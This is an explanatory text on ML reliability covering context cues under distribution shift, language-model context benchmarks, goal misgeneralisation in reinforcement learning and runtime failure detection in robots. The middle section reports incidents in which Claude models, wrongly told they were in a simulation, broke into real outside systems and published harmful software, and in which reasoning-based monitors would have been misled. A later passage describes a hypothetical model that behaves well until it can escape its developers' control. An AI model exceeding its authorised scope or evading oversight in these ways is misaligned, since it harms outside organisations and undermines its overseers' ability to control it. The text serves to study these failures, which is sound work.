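This result applies to ideal models, and real ones can behave differently. If the true relationship is a curve but the model can only fit straight lines, knowing the site may help even under covariate shift, because the model can fit a separate line to each site's part of the curve. A more flexible model could do as well without knowing the site. A model with too little training data may also fail to use a cue that would help.

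A developer can test the criteria by training ordinary models on labelled data from several environments. The first test is whether models predict the environment better from a set of inputs than from a single input. The second is whether they predict the answer better when given the true environment label. If either test shows no gain, other inputs probably won't help.

Müller and colleagues found both kinds of failure in image collections. On PACS, one image was enough to identify the domain almost perfectly. On OfficeHome, other images helped identify the domain, but a model given the true domain label classified objects no better than one without it. The context-aware models had no advantage on either collection, as the theorem predicts.

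### Set-encoders and new environments

A set-encoder is a network that turns a set of inputs into one summary vector, regardless of their order. A simple version calculates features for each input and averages them. A second network takes this summary together with the input to be judged, and predicts the answer. The developer trains both networks together on sets from known environments. In deployment, the operator needs to know that the inputs in a set come from the same environment, but not which one.

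Müller and colleagues first tested this design on artificial data from five environments. Within each environment y rises with x, but in the pooled data y falls as x rises, an example of Simpson's paradox. An input of 2.5 could have come from any of three environments, and larger sets of inputs made it easier to tell which. When the researchers trained on four environments and held out the fifth, the context-aware model clearly outperformed one without context, both in the familiar environments and in the new one.

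A detector can also use the summary to tell whether an environment is new. It applies a threshold to a nearest-neighbour score, as for competence regions, but it scores the summary of a set of inputs instead of the features of one input.

In one test, models predicted bicycle rentals from the weather after training on every season except winter. The table shows their mean squared errors and how well a detector based on each model's features recognised winter.

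| Model | Error, familiar seasons | Error, winter | AUROC for detecting winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single input | 2.21 | 6.08 | 0.582 |
| Input with context set | 2.09 | 5.7 | 1.000 |

A single cold day could belong to several seasons, which may be why the detector based on single inputs did little better than chance. The context set identified winter perfectly but hardly improved the predictions, because the model had never learned how people rent bicycles in winter. The model's winter error also varied so much between runs that the small improvement may be random variation.

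Like the detectors for single inputs, this one detects unfamiliarity, not error. Winter was new and hurt performance, but in the artificial data the context-aware model did well even in the new environment. Rejecting every new environment would have discarded those good predictions.

An operator can switch models instead of rejecting the inputs. A predictive model uses every pattern that helps on familiar data, while a robust model uses only patterns that should hold elsewhere. Müller and colleagues tested this approach by having models classify coloured handwritten digits as below five or not. Some labels are deliberately wrong, so a digit's shape predicts the label only 75% of the time. Background colour predicts it 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the new environment.

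| Method | Accuracy, familiar environments | Accuracy, new environment |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive model | 84.6% | 10.2% |
| Robust model | 72.8% | 73.1% |
| Switching, based on sets | 84.1% | 73.1% |
| Switching, based on single images | 84.0% | 14.0% |

Every combination of digit and colour appears in all three environments, so detecting that the relationship has reversed requires a set of images rather than a single one. After the reversal, most of the digits in the set have the other colour. Switching on this basis gave nearly the best available accuracy in both settings.

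The test assumed that a robust model was already available and that it would do better in any new environment. But if colour predicted the label 95% of the time in some new environment, switching to the robust model would reduce accuracy from about 95% to 75%. The set shows that the environment has changed, but the developer has to decide in advance which model to trust when that happens.

### Learning from earlier inputs

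Averaging a set into one summary can hide an individual earlier input that happens to be relevant. Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023), in *Context is Environment*, propose in-context risk minimisation (ICRM), which lets the model examine each earlier input separately. They use a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and train it as follows:

1. Choose a training environment at random and draw a sequence of labelled examples from it.
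2. Have the model predict the label of each example from its input and the inputs that came before it, but not their labels.
3. Adjust the model to reduce its errors over the sequence, then repeat with another environment.

In deployment, unlabelled inputs from one environment arrive in order, and each becomes context for the next. In-context learning in language models usually differs in that the examples in the prompt include their answers.

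Gupta and colleagues prove several results about an ideal version of this method. With no earlier inputs, it makes the same predictions as a model trained on the pooled data, so its first estimate in the two-hospital example would be a 50% chance of illness. As inputs accumulate from a familiar environment, it approaches the best model for that environment, provided the inputs reveal what is relevant about it. In the example, the estimate would move towards 90% at A or 10% at B. The method improves on the pooled model if I(Y; E | X) > 0, the same requirement that Müller and colleagues impose. Under some further assumptions, even one earlier input helps, and each additional one improves predictions further.

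Handling new environments requires stronger assumptions. In the simplest case that Gupta and colleagues analyse, the inputs with each label form a Gaussian cloud, whose position and spread depend on the environment. Unlabelled inputs can reveal two clouds but not which label belongs to each. The method assigns the labels by comparing the clouds with those from the training environments. Suppose readings average 10 for healthy patients and 20 for ill ones in training, and the readings at a new hospital cluster around 14 and 24. The closest match labels the cloud around 24 "ill", which is correct if both averages have risen by 4. But if the new hospital's test gives ill patients the lower readings, the method gets the diagnoses backwards.

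The theorem excludes such cases by requiring the new environment to be closer to some training environment than to any training environment with its labels swapped. Under this condition, the best possible predictions are still achievable even if the new environment is quite different from the training environments. But the operator can't check the condition without labels, since both versions of the new hospital produce the same readings.

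Gupta and colleagues start from the claim that no earlier method had convincingly beaten ordinary training on pooled data across the standard benchmarks. They attribute this partly to methods that try to remove all information about the environment, which can also remove information the model needs. In their own experiments, they report significant improvements in new environments.

A description of the audience in a prompt has the same function as an environment label. For example, a language model should write a different poem about gravity for a teenager than for a physics graduate. Such descriptions are more flexible than labels because a model can interpret ones it never saw in training.

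### Context supplied in a prompt

The theory shows how much a context cue could help, but a language model may not make full use of it. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created the benchmark CL-bench to measure how well models learn from context. Experts wrote 500 contexts with information that is invented, altered or too obscure for models to have learned much about in training. One describes the laws of a fictional country, and others contain new game rules or product manuals. Each context comes with several tasks, 1,899 in total. Without the contexts, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks.

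Ten leading models solved an average of 17.2% of the tasks when given the contexts. The table shows five of these models. A single failed answer can ignore one part of the context and misuse another.

| Model | Tasks solved | Failures that ignored context | Failures that misused context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7% | 55.3% | 61.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1% | 56.0% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.1% | 59.3% | 65.4% |
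| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8% | 56.3% | 65.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2% | 66.1% | 60.0% |

Better models tended to ignore the context less often, but they misused it about as often as weaker ones. In one task, a user asked for an urgent drone delivery of hazardous material and told the model to call a function that would override the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly found no such function in the supplied manual, but the safe alternative it proposed left out the airspace request that the manual required.

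These scores may understate how good the models are in practice, because a task counts as solved only if the answer meets all of its criteria, and the average task has 16.6. If a model had a 92% chance of meeting each of 17 criteria independently, it would solve only 24% of such tasks. Another language model grades the answers, and when people checked 100 of its judgements, they agreed with more than 90% of them.

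On average, models solved about 12% of the tasks that required them to work out a rule from data in the context, compared with 17% to 19% in the three categories where the context stated the relevant knowledge or procedure. Longer inputs lowered the scores of all the models shown in the length comparison. More reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score only slightly, from 21.2% to 23.7%.

At most 3.3% of any model's failures involved a refusal, so the absence of a refusal was little evidence that a model had understood the context. A refusal did not show that the context was inadequate either, because refusals usually cited insufficient context even though the context contained everything necessary.

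A second benchmark, *CL-bench Life* (2026), has 405 tasks that use everyday material such as messy group chats and fragmented records of people's activities. In April 2026, the best of ten models solved 19.3% of the tasks, and the average was 13.8%. Developers have since released more capable models, so both sets of scores probably understate what current models can do.

### When the stated context is false

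A model that relies on a context cue will make mistakes if the cue is wrong. In the two-hospital example, if a share w of patients have the wrong site label, accuracy is 0.9(1 − w) + 0.1w, or 0.9 − 0.8w. With one label in ten wrong, accuracy falls from 90% to 82%, and with half of them wrong, the labels are useless. Comparing the label with other evidence about where the patient came from could reduce these mistakes, but the model would then have to weight the two.

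Language models faced a similar decision in four incidents that Anthropic analysed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). During security tests, Anthropic's Claude models were given prompts stating that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had left them connected, and they broke into real systems belonging to outside organisations.

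The statement gave the models good reason to expect a simulation, but evidence against it should have added up. Suppose the prompt justifies 99% confidence in a simulation, and each new observation is three times as likely on the real internet. The odds of being on the real internet start at 1 to 99 and triple each time:

| Observations | Odds (real : simulated) | Probability of being real |
|---|---|---|
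| 0 | 1 : 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 3 : 99 | 3% |
| 3 | 27 : 99 | 21% |
| 5 | 243 : 99 | 71% |
| 8 | 6,561 : 99 | 99% |

The eight observations together justify abandoning the statement, though no single one does. A model that dismisses each in turn and returns to its original 99% confidence will never revise that estimate. The calculation assumes the observations are independent. An elaborate simulation could produce many realistic details at once, so a model that assigns more probability to such a simulation could reasonably need more evidence.

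To find out how the models interpreted this evidence, Anthropic compared their reasoning during two of the incidents with the judgements of separate copies of them. It gave each copy one observation from the incident, without the preceding context.

| Model | Observations judged real during the incident | Observations judged real in isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1% | 79% |
| Internal research model | 31% | 66% |

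Part of the gap may come from the method. The copies answered a direct question, while Mythos 5 did not address the question in 27% of its actions. The copies also had not seen the statement about the simulation. That statement could justify a different conclusion, but it should not make signs of the real internet count as evidence of a simulation. Yet when real security scanners installed software that Mythos 5 had published, it treated the scanners as scripted parts of the exercise.

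The research model's figures cover only the period when it was debating whether the internet was real, which partly explains why it judged more observations to be real. It ran its own tests and still reached the wrong conclusion. When Anthropic replayed this period, the model concluded 75% of the time that it was in a simulation.

If the false statement had been the only cause, stronger evidence that their targets were real should have made the models more cautious. Anthropic tested this by replaying Mythos 5 from two points in its incident with edited evidence. At the later point, when signs of a real system were added, the share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it acted outside its test environment in about 45% of runs with or without them. Only an explicit message that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from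 publishing harmful software by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of runs.

The research model stopped during its incident after recognising the name of a real company, but it stopped in only 5.5% of replays from that point, each lasting up to ten actions. It never stopped when Anthropic replaced the company with an obviously fictional one, and it always stopped when Anthropic inserted a sentence into its reasoning stating that the situation was real. The evidence therefore affected this model's behaviour, but rarely made it stop unless its reasoning stated outright that the situation was real.

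The timing of a cue mattered too. Anthropic added a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came right before its next action, but in 40% when it took three turns in between. Without the reminder, it never stopped. A correct statement at the start of a long task may therefore have little influence by the end.

In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. The company shared a name with the fictional target, and the prompt did not specify which systems were in scope. Adding clues that the attack was unauthorised made the model much less likely to continue. Checking whether the model knew it was on the real internet would not have caught this mistake.

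The incidents also show a problem with using a model's reasoning to explain or monitor its behaviour. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to a simulation. It revised this explanation after publishing *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) in July. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, and that it had relied too heavily on what they wrote. The false cue that misled the model in the Mythos 5 incident would also have misled one of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event. The monitor would have missed the incident because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

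It is unclear whether Mythos 5 privately doubted the simulation. When Anthropic interrupted replays to ask about real-world harm, the model acknowledged that it was possible in 27% of answers if the question came as a private note, and in 13% otherwise. Tools for interpreting the network's internal activity gave weak signs of unstated doubt, but these tools can produce false explanations. The July account may still be partly right, since an unambiguous correction did stop the original plan.

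In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating that their environment was simulated. That statement was true in this test, so the result doesn't show whether they would recognise a false one.

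## Competent behaviour aimed at the wrong goal

A model that skilfully pursues an unintended goal may show neither low confidence nor poor performance. The clearest examples come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. At each step, the agent's network assigns a probability to every available action. A high probability means that training favoured that action in situations that the network represents similarly, perhaps for a reason that no longer applies.

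Skill is no better as evidence that an agent has the right goal, because an agent that has learned to jump over obstacles can use that ability to reach any destination. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) argue in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a capable agent with the wrong goal may be more dangerous than an incompetent one, because it can use its abilities to bring about very bad outcomes, while an incompetent agent only causes accidents.

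*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that showed both kinds of failure. The agent earned rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it could follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they gave it a partner that always took a wrong order, it still crossed the obstacles easily, but it followed the partner and scored far worse than random behaviour would have. It kept following the partner even though its input included the penalties it was receiving.

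### The CoinRun experiment

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels with different layouts, but with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested it on levels with the coin in a random accessible place. The agent generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level.

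The reward was correct throughout training. But going to the coin and going to the right-hand end earned the same points on every training level, so the reward did not favour either goal.

The researchers then trained more agents, placing the coin randomly in a varying share of the training levels. They measured two rates:

- **Capability failure:** the agent dies or gets stuck, and reaches neither the coin nor the end. They measured this on levels like those in training.
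- **Goal misgeneralisation:** the agent misses the coin and reaches the end. They measured this on levels with randomly placed coins.

Some agents reach the coin by accident, so the researchers also calculated how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. The agent trained only with coins at the end of the level missed the coin slightly less often than it would have if the coin were invisible. When just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins, goal misgeneralisation became much rarer, and more randomisation reduced it further. The agent had learned to get through new levels by training on varied layouts, but it needed varied coin positions to learn to look for the coin.

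Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm. Placing coins anywhere in the last 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to collect them anywhere in new levels. Other tasks need more variety in training. Langosco and colleagues used a maze where a mouse should find cheese, and varied the cheese's position within a region in the upper right corner. The agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

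Ordinary training also gives little weight to rare levels that separate the two goals. Suppose the coin is away from the end in 1% of levels, and an agent that ignores it scores 0 there instead of 10. This lowers the agent's average score by only 0.1 points. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that minimises the worst regret on any level, where regret is the gap between the agent's score and the best possible one. This agent's worst regret is 10, so such training would strongly penalise ignoring the coin. The paper proves that an idealised version is robust to goal misgeneralisation, while ordinary training is not. In experiments, current versions were more robust than ordinary training but still sometimes produced agents with the wrong goal.

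### Separating inability from a wrong goal

A low score doesn't show which kind of failure has occurred, so Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path. The agent may be pursuing a goal from a list of possible goals, or it may have no goal and be following a fixed rule that links each observation to an action. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the score is low but the first explanation makes the path more probable.

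They tested this definition on paths they constructed in a small grid. In the table, a lower number means the explanation makes the path more probable.

| Behaviour | −log probability, pursuing a goal | −log probability, following a rule | Probability of having a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
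| Wanders at random until it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The calculation identifies the capability failure in the third row, but it gives the same probability to the agent that goes to the wrong place and the one that finds the goal wherever it is. Telling those two apart requires the score, or some other statement of what the agent should have done. Someone also has to supply the list of possible goals, and the calculation becomes impractical in large environments.

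Shah and colleagues offer a definition that applies to any learning system. It assumes that the feedback in training was correct. Goal misgeneralisation then occurs in a new setting if:

1. the model has the capabilities it needs to achieve the intended goal there;
2. its behaviour does not achieve that goal;
3. its behaviour does achieve some other goal.

The first condition is the main addition to the earlier definition. A model counts as capable of a task if tuning it to do the task well is quick compared with training a model from scratch. Tuning might mean changing the prompt or training briefly on a few examples. If light tuning produces the intended behaviour, the model probably had the ability already and was using it for something else. If only lengthy training works, the model originally failed because it lacked the ability.

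Shah and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that books flights for a user called Alice. It gives each flight a score based on its cost, its number of stops and whether it includes a night flight, then books the flight with the highest score. Alice's preferences correspond to

−cost − 5 × stops − 3 × night

but the assistant has learned

cost − 5 × stops + 2 × night

The first three flights below come from one of Alice's past choices. The last two come from a new one, added to show the difference.

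| Flight | Cost | Stops | Night | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past, chosen by Alice | 7 | 0 | Yes | −10 | 9 |
| Past | 4 | 1 | Yes | −12 | 1 |
| Past | 8 | 1 | No | −13 | 3 |
| New | 3 | 0 | No | −3 | 3 |
| New | 9 | 0 | Yes | −12 | 11 |

Both formulas select the flight Alice chose in the past, because both strongly penalise stops. In the new choice, the assistant books the expensive night flight. Changing two of its weights would make it book the cheap daytime one, so it has the necessary ability but the wrong goal. If Alice had wanted the trip with the fewest daytime flights, the failure would be one of capability, because the assistant doesn't count daytime flights and no choice of weights could make it find that trip.

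The test is less clear for a neural network, because nobody can simply replace its goal. Suppose an agent needs 200 million training steps to learn from scratch to collect randomly placed coins. If an existing agent learns this with 2 million steps of fine-tuning, it probably had most of the ability already. If it needs 150 million, the fine-tuning has taught it a new skill. There is no agreed cut-off between these cases, and Shah and colleagues call their definition of capability provisional.

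### Which goal did the agent learn?

Training data often fit several goals, so it can be unclear which one to attribute to a model. The CoinRun agent, for example, might have learned to move right or to head for the wall at the end. Shah and colleagues accept this ambiguity. They also don't require the model to represent a goal internally, so their definition describes only what the behaviour achieves.

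The intended goal can be unclear too. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut imagines a robot that has learned to make coffee on an uncluttered surface and then encounters a vase. Its training doesn't establish whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This is goal misgeneralisation if the designers meant the agent to seek lines, but not if they meant it to seek yellow objects, and the training reward fits either goal.

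Describing a classifier's behaviour in terms of goals can add little. Shah and colleagues describe a classifier that was more likely to label a skin lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler. They interpret the classifier as having the goal of detecting rulers, but we could equally say that it relied on a misleading feature and made errors.

For agents, however, further tests can rule out some possible goals. The next table compares three explanations of the CoinRun agent's behaviour. The invisible-coin test comes from Shah and colleagues, and the other results come from Langosco and colleagues.

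| Test | If it seeks the coin | If it moves right | If it seeks the wall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end | Goes to the end | Goes to the end | Goes to the end | Goes to the end |
| Coin elsewhere | Goes to the coin | Goes to the end | Goes to the end | Usually goes to the end |
| Coin elsewhere and invisible | Scores less than with a visible coin | Scores about the same | Scores about the same | Scores about the same |
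| End wall that the agent can pass through | Goes to the coin | Passes through | Stays at the wall | Passes through in all 114 cases |

The first test can't distinguish the goals, and the next two count against coin-seeking. Only the last separates moving right from seeking the wall.

The agent's training used a second component, the critic, which estimates future reward. The critic gave the highest values to positions beside the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Someone who examined only the critic might have reached a different conclusion and expected the agent to stop at the wall.

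Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether agents' choices in new situations form a consistent pattern. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes. They then gave each agent 276 different pairs of objects, with 100 trials per pair, and recorded which object it reached first. Their model assigns every object a score, and predicts that

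P(agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

If A scores 2, B scores 1 and C scores 0, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. For each agent, the researchers fitted the 24 scores to three quarters of the pairs and tested them on the rest. In 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. The agents never had to choose between two such objects in training, so this consistency was not inevitable.

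This is good evidence that varied tests can reveal what an agent will pursue, at least when testers know which features to vary. Those features are hard to guess in advance. Brown and Young's agents generally followed shape more than colour, but the agent that preferred the yellow gem followed colour. Goals from an early stage of training could also persist after a second stage with a different goal, so testers can't predict what an agent will pursue from its latest training objective alone.

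Varied tests have two other limits. First, testers may not think of the variation that matters, since many features of the world stay fixed throughout training. Shah and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book restaurants for a user's social meetings, and kept doing so when the user preferred video calls. Second, if a model can recognise a test, passing it is weak evidence about the model's goal. Shah and colleagues also describe a hypothetical model that knows its developers may shut it down if it behaves badly, and therefore acts as intended until it can avoid their control.

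Even after tests show that two goals differ, someone has to say which one is intended. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning on levels where the coin had been moved, without reward information there, and generalised to the intended goal. In principle, an agent can learn from such levels that "move right" and "get the coin" are different goals, but without rewards or human feedback it can't learn from them which one its designers meant.

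### Asking a mentor for help

An agent could ask for help when it notices something unfamiliar. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one agent with the coin at the end of the level and a second, the mentor, with the coin in random places. At each step on new levels, the first agent could either take its own action or ask the mentor for one. They compared methods for deciding when to ask, at the same rate of asking, over 1,000 levels.

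They tested three ways of deciding when to ask:

- Five scores used the agent's action probabilities or logits. For example, the agent asked if the probability of its most likely action was below a threshold.
- Deep-SVDD, an anomaly detector, learned to enclose familiar observations in the smallest possible sphere. The agent asked if a new observation was too far from the centre. One version used the raw image and another used the agent's internal features.
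- A simple rule ignored the observation and asked with a fixed probability at every step.

All of them did better than never asking. The simple rule roughly matched Deep-SVDD and clearly beat the five action-based scores, which performed about as well as each other.

The timing of the requests probably explains this result. With the action-based scores, the agent mostly asked for help when it reached the right-hand wall and found no coin. It rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of a level, which was the important difference from training. The simple rule spread requests over the whole level, so the agent often got help before it passed the coin. Deep-SVDD with internal features also spread its requests, but the researchers found no correlation between those requests and the appearance of the coin.

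To see how much better a rule could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two networks on the new levels to decide when to ask. Both did much better than the other methods, but this training would be impossible in most real deployments because it requires experience of the conditions the agent will meet. The table shows how often the two networks asked.

| Input to the network | Coin present | Coin absent |
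|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| The first agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

When the network received the raw image as input, it learned to request help when a coin appeared, but when it received the agent's features, it requested help near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's features do not represent the coin at all. If so, a detector that uses only those features could not detect that the coin has moved.

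This also makes it less certain that CoinRun meets Shah and colleagues' definition. An agent that doesn't register the coin may need to learn to detect it before it can pursue it, which might take more than light tuning. The evidence is mixed, because the original agent missed the coin slightly less often than expected for an agent that could not see it. But *CoinRun*, which reports that its standard agent did 3.63% better than a baseline, suggests that the agent may simply have learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. A direct test would be to train the agent briefly on levels with moved coins and compare its progress with that of a new agent.

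Plaut, one of the researchers, also reports results from a follow-up by Czempin and colleagues (2026), in which the mentor keeps control for the rest of the level after the first request. The two best methods were the maximum action probability and the same rule of asking with a fixed probability at each step. Deep-SVDD and an ensemble did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to hand it to the mentor. All methods averaged roughly 8.2 to 9.6 out of 10, so there was little room for improvement.

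In this version, the simple rule acts like a time limit. If the agent has a 1% chance of asking at each step, the chance that it has handed over control is 39% after 50 steps and 87% after 200. An agent that finishes quickly rarely needs the mentor, while an agent that has passed the coin and reached the wall eventually gets help. Letting the mentor keep control may also explain why the maximum probability did better than in the first study, since a request at the wall is more useful if the mentor can go back for the coin.

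However, the rule doesn't detect a wrong goal. It works because reaching the wall does no harm and leaves time to correct the mistake. Plaut suggests changing the game so that the agent dies when it achieves the wrong goal. Help triggered by a lack of success would then often come too late.

Choosing when to ask for help is also difficult in other tasks. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including games and simulated robot tasks, and penalised the agent for each step that an expert controlled. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of what was possible. The tests covered unfamiliar tasks in general, not wrong goals specifically.

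Asking for help has some theoretical support. Plaut describes a proof that an agent can perform nearly as well as its mentor while asking less and less often, even if some mistakes are permanent. The proof assumes that knowledge transfers between similar situations and that the agent can measure similarity perfectly. An agent whose features omit the coin would not meet the second assumption, because a level with the coin moved could look the same to it as one with the coin in its usual place. Plaut also concedes that a misaligned agent might avoid asking, and so recommends the approach as part of training, not as a way to catch misaligned agents after deployment.

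### Evidence from language models

Shah and colleagues give an early example from Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Their prompt contained ten worked arithmetic examples, each with exactly two unknown quantities, in which the computer asked for both values and then gave the answer. When the researchers gave Gopher an expression with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it tended to ask a needless question, such as what 6 was, before answering. It behaved as if its goal were to ask at least one question, although the prompt included an instruction to answer once all the values were known.

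This fits the definition fairly well. Gopher could do the arithmetic, and its questions were appropriate when there were one or three unknowns. Adding an example without unknowns to the prompt would be a simple test of whether it could also answer directly.

Their second example is weaker. InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have learned on harmless questions to aim for informative answers, and then pursued that goal on harmful questions too. But the people who rated its answers in training had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded such answers. If so, the fault lies in the feedback, and the case is not goal misgeneralisation.

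Plaut notes that researchers have paid much more attention to reward hacking in language models, where a model exploits a flaw in its reward, than to goal misgeneralisation, and knows of no systematic study of the latter in these models. Plaut also writes that researchers have demonstrated goal misgeneralisation only in video games, which overlooks the Gopher example. One obstacle to a systematic study is that developers rarely publish the enormous datasets they use for initial training. A situation absent from a model's later training may be common in that earlier data, so it is hard to establish which situations are unfamiliar to the model.

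The security incidents that Anthropic analysed meet part of the definition. Claude Mythos 5 remained highly capable, and its behaviour was consistent with the goal of completing the exercise regardless of the limits. A well-timed reminder of the scope usually stopped this behaviour. That is close to testing capability with light prompting, and it suggests that the model could have behaved as intended.

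But the case is not a clear example. The model may have been pursuing an acceptable goal while believing the false statement in its prompt. It is also unclear whether its training feedback was correct. If training had rewarded it for exceeding a task's limits to complete it, the incident would be evidence of a flawed reward instead.

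## Detecting failure in robots as they act

A robot that stacks blocks makes dozens of decisions in one attempt, and each affects what it sees next. If each of 50 steps had a 1% chance of an unrecoverable slip, the robot would complete about 61% of its attempts. Small mistakes can also compound by putting the robot in a position that its training never covered, where its next action is likely to be worse. An alarm has to come before the attempt ends to be useful, when nobody yet knows whether the attempt will succeed.

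Most of the robots discussed here use imitation learning. Their policy, the network that chooses movements from camera images and joint positions, learns from recordings of people doing the task. *EqC* (2026) labels each run by its outcome alone. It notes that a policy may handle an unfamiliar scene without help, and that runs in ordinary conditions often fail because an object slips, something blocks the view or control errors build up.

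Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, tested policies on three simulated tasks, both in familiar conditions and with changes such as different block sizes. We can use the policies' success rates to estimate how well a perfect OOD detector would have detected failure by flagging every run with changed conditions.

| Task | Success, familiar | Success, changed | Failures missed | Successes interrupted |
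|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 89% of 100 runs | 57% of 300 | 11 of 140 | 171 of 260 |
| Stacking blocks | 60% of 200 runs | 36% of 600 | 80 of 464 | 216 of 336 |
| Pushing a T-shape into place | 40% of 150 runs | 29% of 150 | 90 of 196 | 44 of 104 |

### Two scores and one alarm

FIPER, the method that Römer and colleagues propose, looks for signs of trouble in both the robot's observations and its plans. The policy plans a short sequence of actions, carries out part of it, then looks again and makes a new plan. In a rope-folding task, for example, it plans 16 actions and carries out eight. At each planning step, FIPER does the following:

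1. **Score the observation.** A network with fixed random weights converts the policy's features for the observation into a list of numbers. A second network has learned to reproduce those numbers on successful runs. The novelty score is the distance between the two outputs, which tends to be larger for unfamiliar observations.
2. **Score the plan.** The policy generates many alternative plans for the same observation. FIPER measures how scattered they are.
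3. **Add up recent scores.** It sums each score over a window of recent planning steps, so that a brief oddity is less likely to trigger an alarm.
4. **Compare with thresholds.** It raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds.

FIPER measures scatter by dividing space into cells and counting how many plans put the robot's hand in each cell at a given future moment. It calculates the entropy of this distribution in bits and sums it over all the moments in the plan. If 16 of 32 plans pass to the left of an obstacle and 16 to the right, with each group in a single cell, the entropy at that moment is 1 bit, however far apart the cells are. If the plans are spread evenly over eight cells, it is 3 bits. Variance would be a poor substitute because it could be high when the policy simply has two good routes.

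The next table shows how the two scores combine.

| Observations | Plans | Alarm? | If the run succeeds | If the run fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Consistent | No | An ordinary run continues | FIPER misses a confident mistake in a familiar scene |
| Unfamiliar | Consistent | No | The policy handles a new scene without interruption | FIPER misses a confident mistake in a new scene |
| Familiar | Scattered | No | Temporary indecision does no harm | FIPER misses a failure that looks normal in the policy's features |
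| Unfamiliar | Scattered | Yes | The alarm is false | FIPER catches the failure |

The second row shows the main advantage over a novelty detector, but also a serious blind spot. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) gives the example of a robot that confidently places an object in the wrong location. Like the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin, it moves competently towards the wrong outcome. The proposed remedy, Sentinel, combines a fast check for erratic actions with a vision-language model that compares video of the run with a description of the task. The description provides an independent statement of what the robot is meant to do, which FIPER lacks. However, the model needs a longer stretch of video to detect that the robot is making no progress.

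### Thresholds from successful runs

FIPER needs no examples of failure. It can set its thresholds by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses the scores of earlier successful runs to limit false alarms.

Suppose a developer records the highest score in each of 19 successful runs. To limit false alarms to 10% of successful runs, the developer ranks these scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the score in position ⌈(19 + 1) × 0.9⌉ = 18. If the three highest scores are 7.1, 7.8 and 9.0, the threshold is 7.8. The highest score in a new successful run from the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 20 positions in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks 19th or 20th, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%.

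The calculation uses the highest score in each run, so the 10% limit covers the whole run, however many times the detector checks it. The limit also applies to FIPER's combined alarm, which goes off only when both scores exceed their thresholds, and so can't go off more often than an alarm based on either score alone. If each score has a 5% limit, requiring both keeps the limit at 5%, while accepting either would raise it to 10%.

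A conformal band is a threshold that changes during the run. The developer uses some successful runs to calculate the average score at each moment, and others to decide how far above that average the threshold should be. The band can therefore flag a score that is normal late in the task but suspicious near the start. But a robot that grasps an object on its second attempt falls behind the usual schedule, which could cause a false alarm.

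The guarantee doesn't cover successful runs in new conditions or how many failures the detector will catch. A detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. With ten calibration runs, the number Römer and colleagues used for each real-robot task, even a threshold equal to the highest score seen can only limit the false-alarm rate to 1/11, or 9.1%. A 5% limit needs at least 19 runs.

### How well FIPER worked

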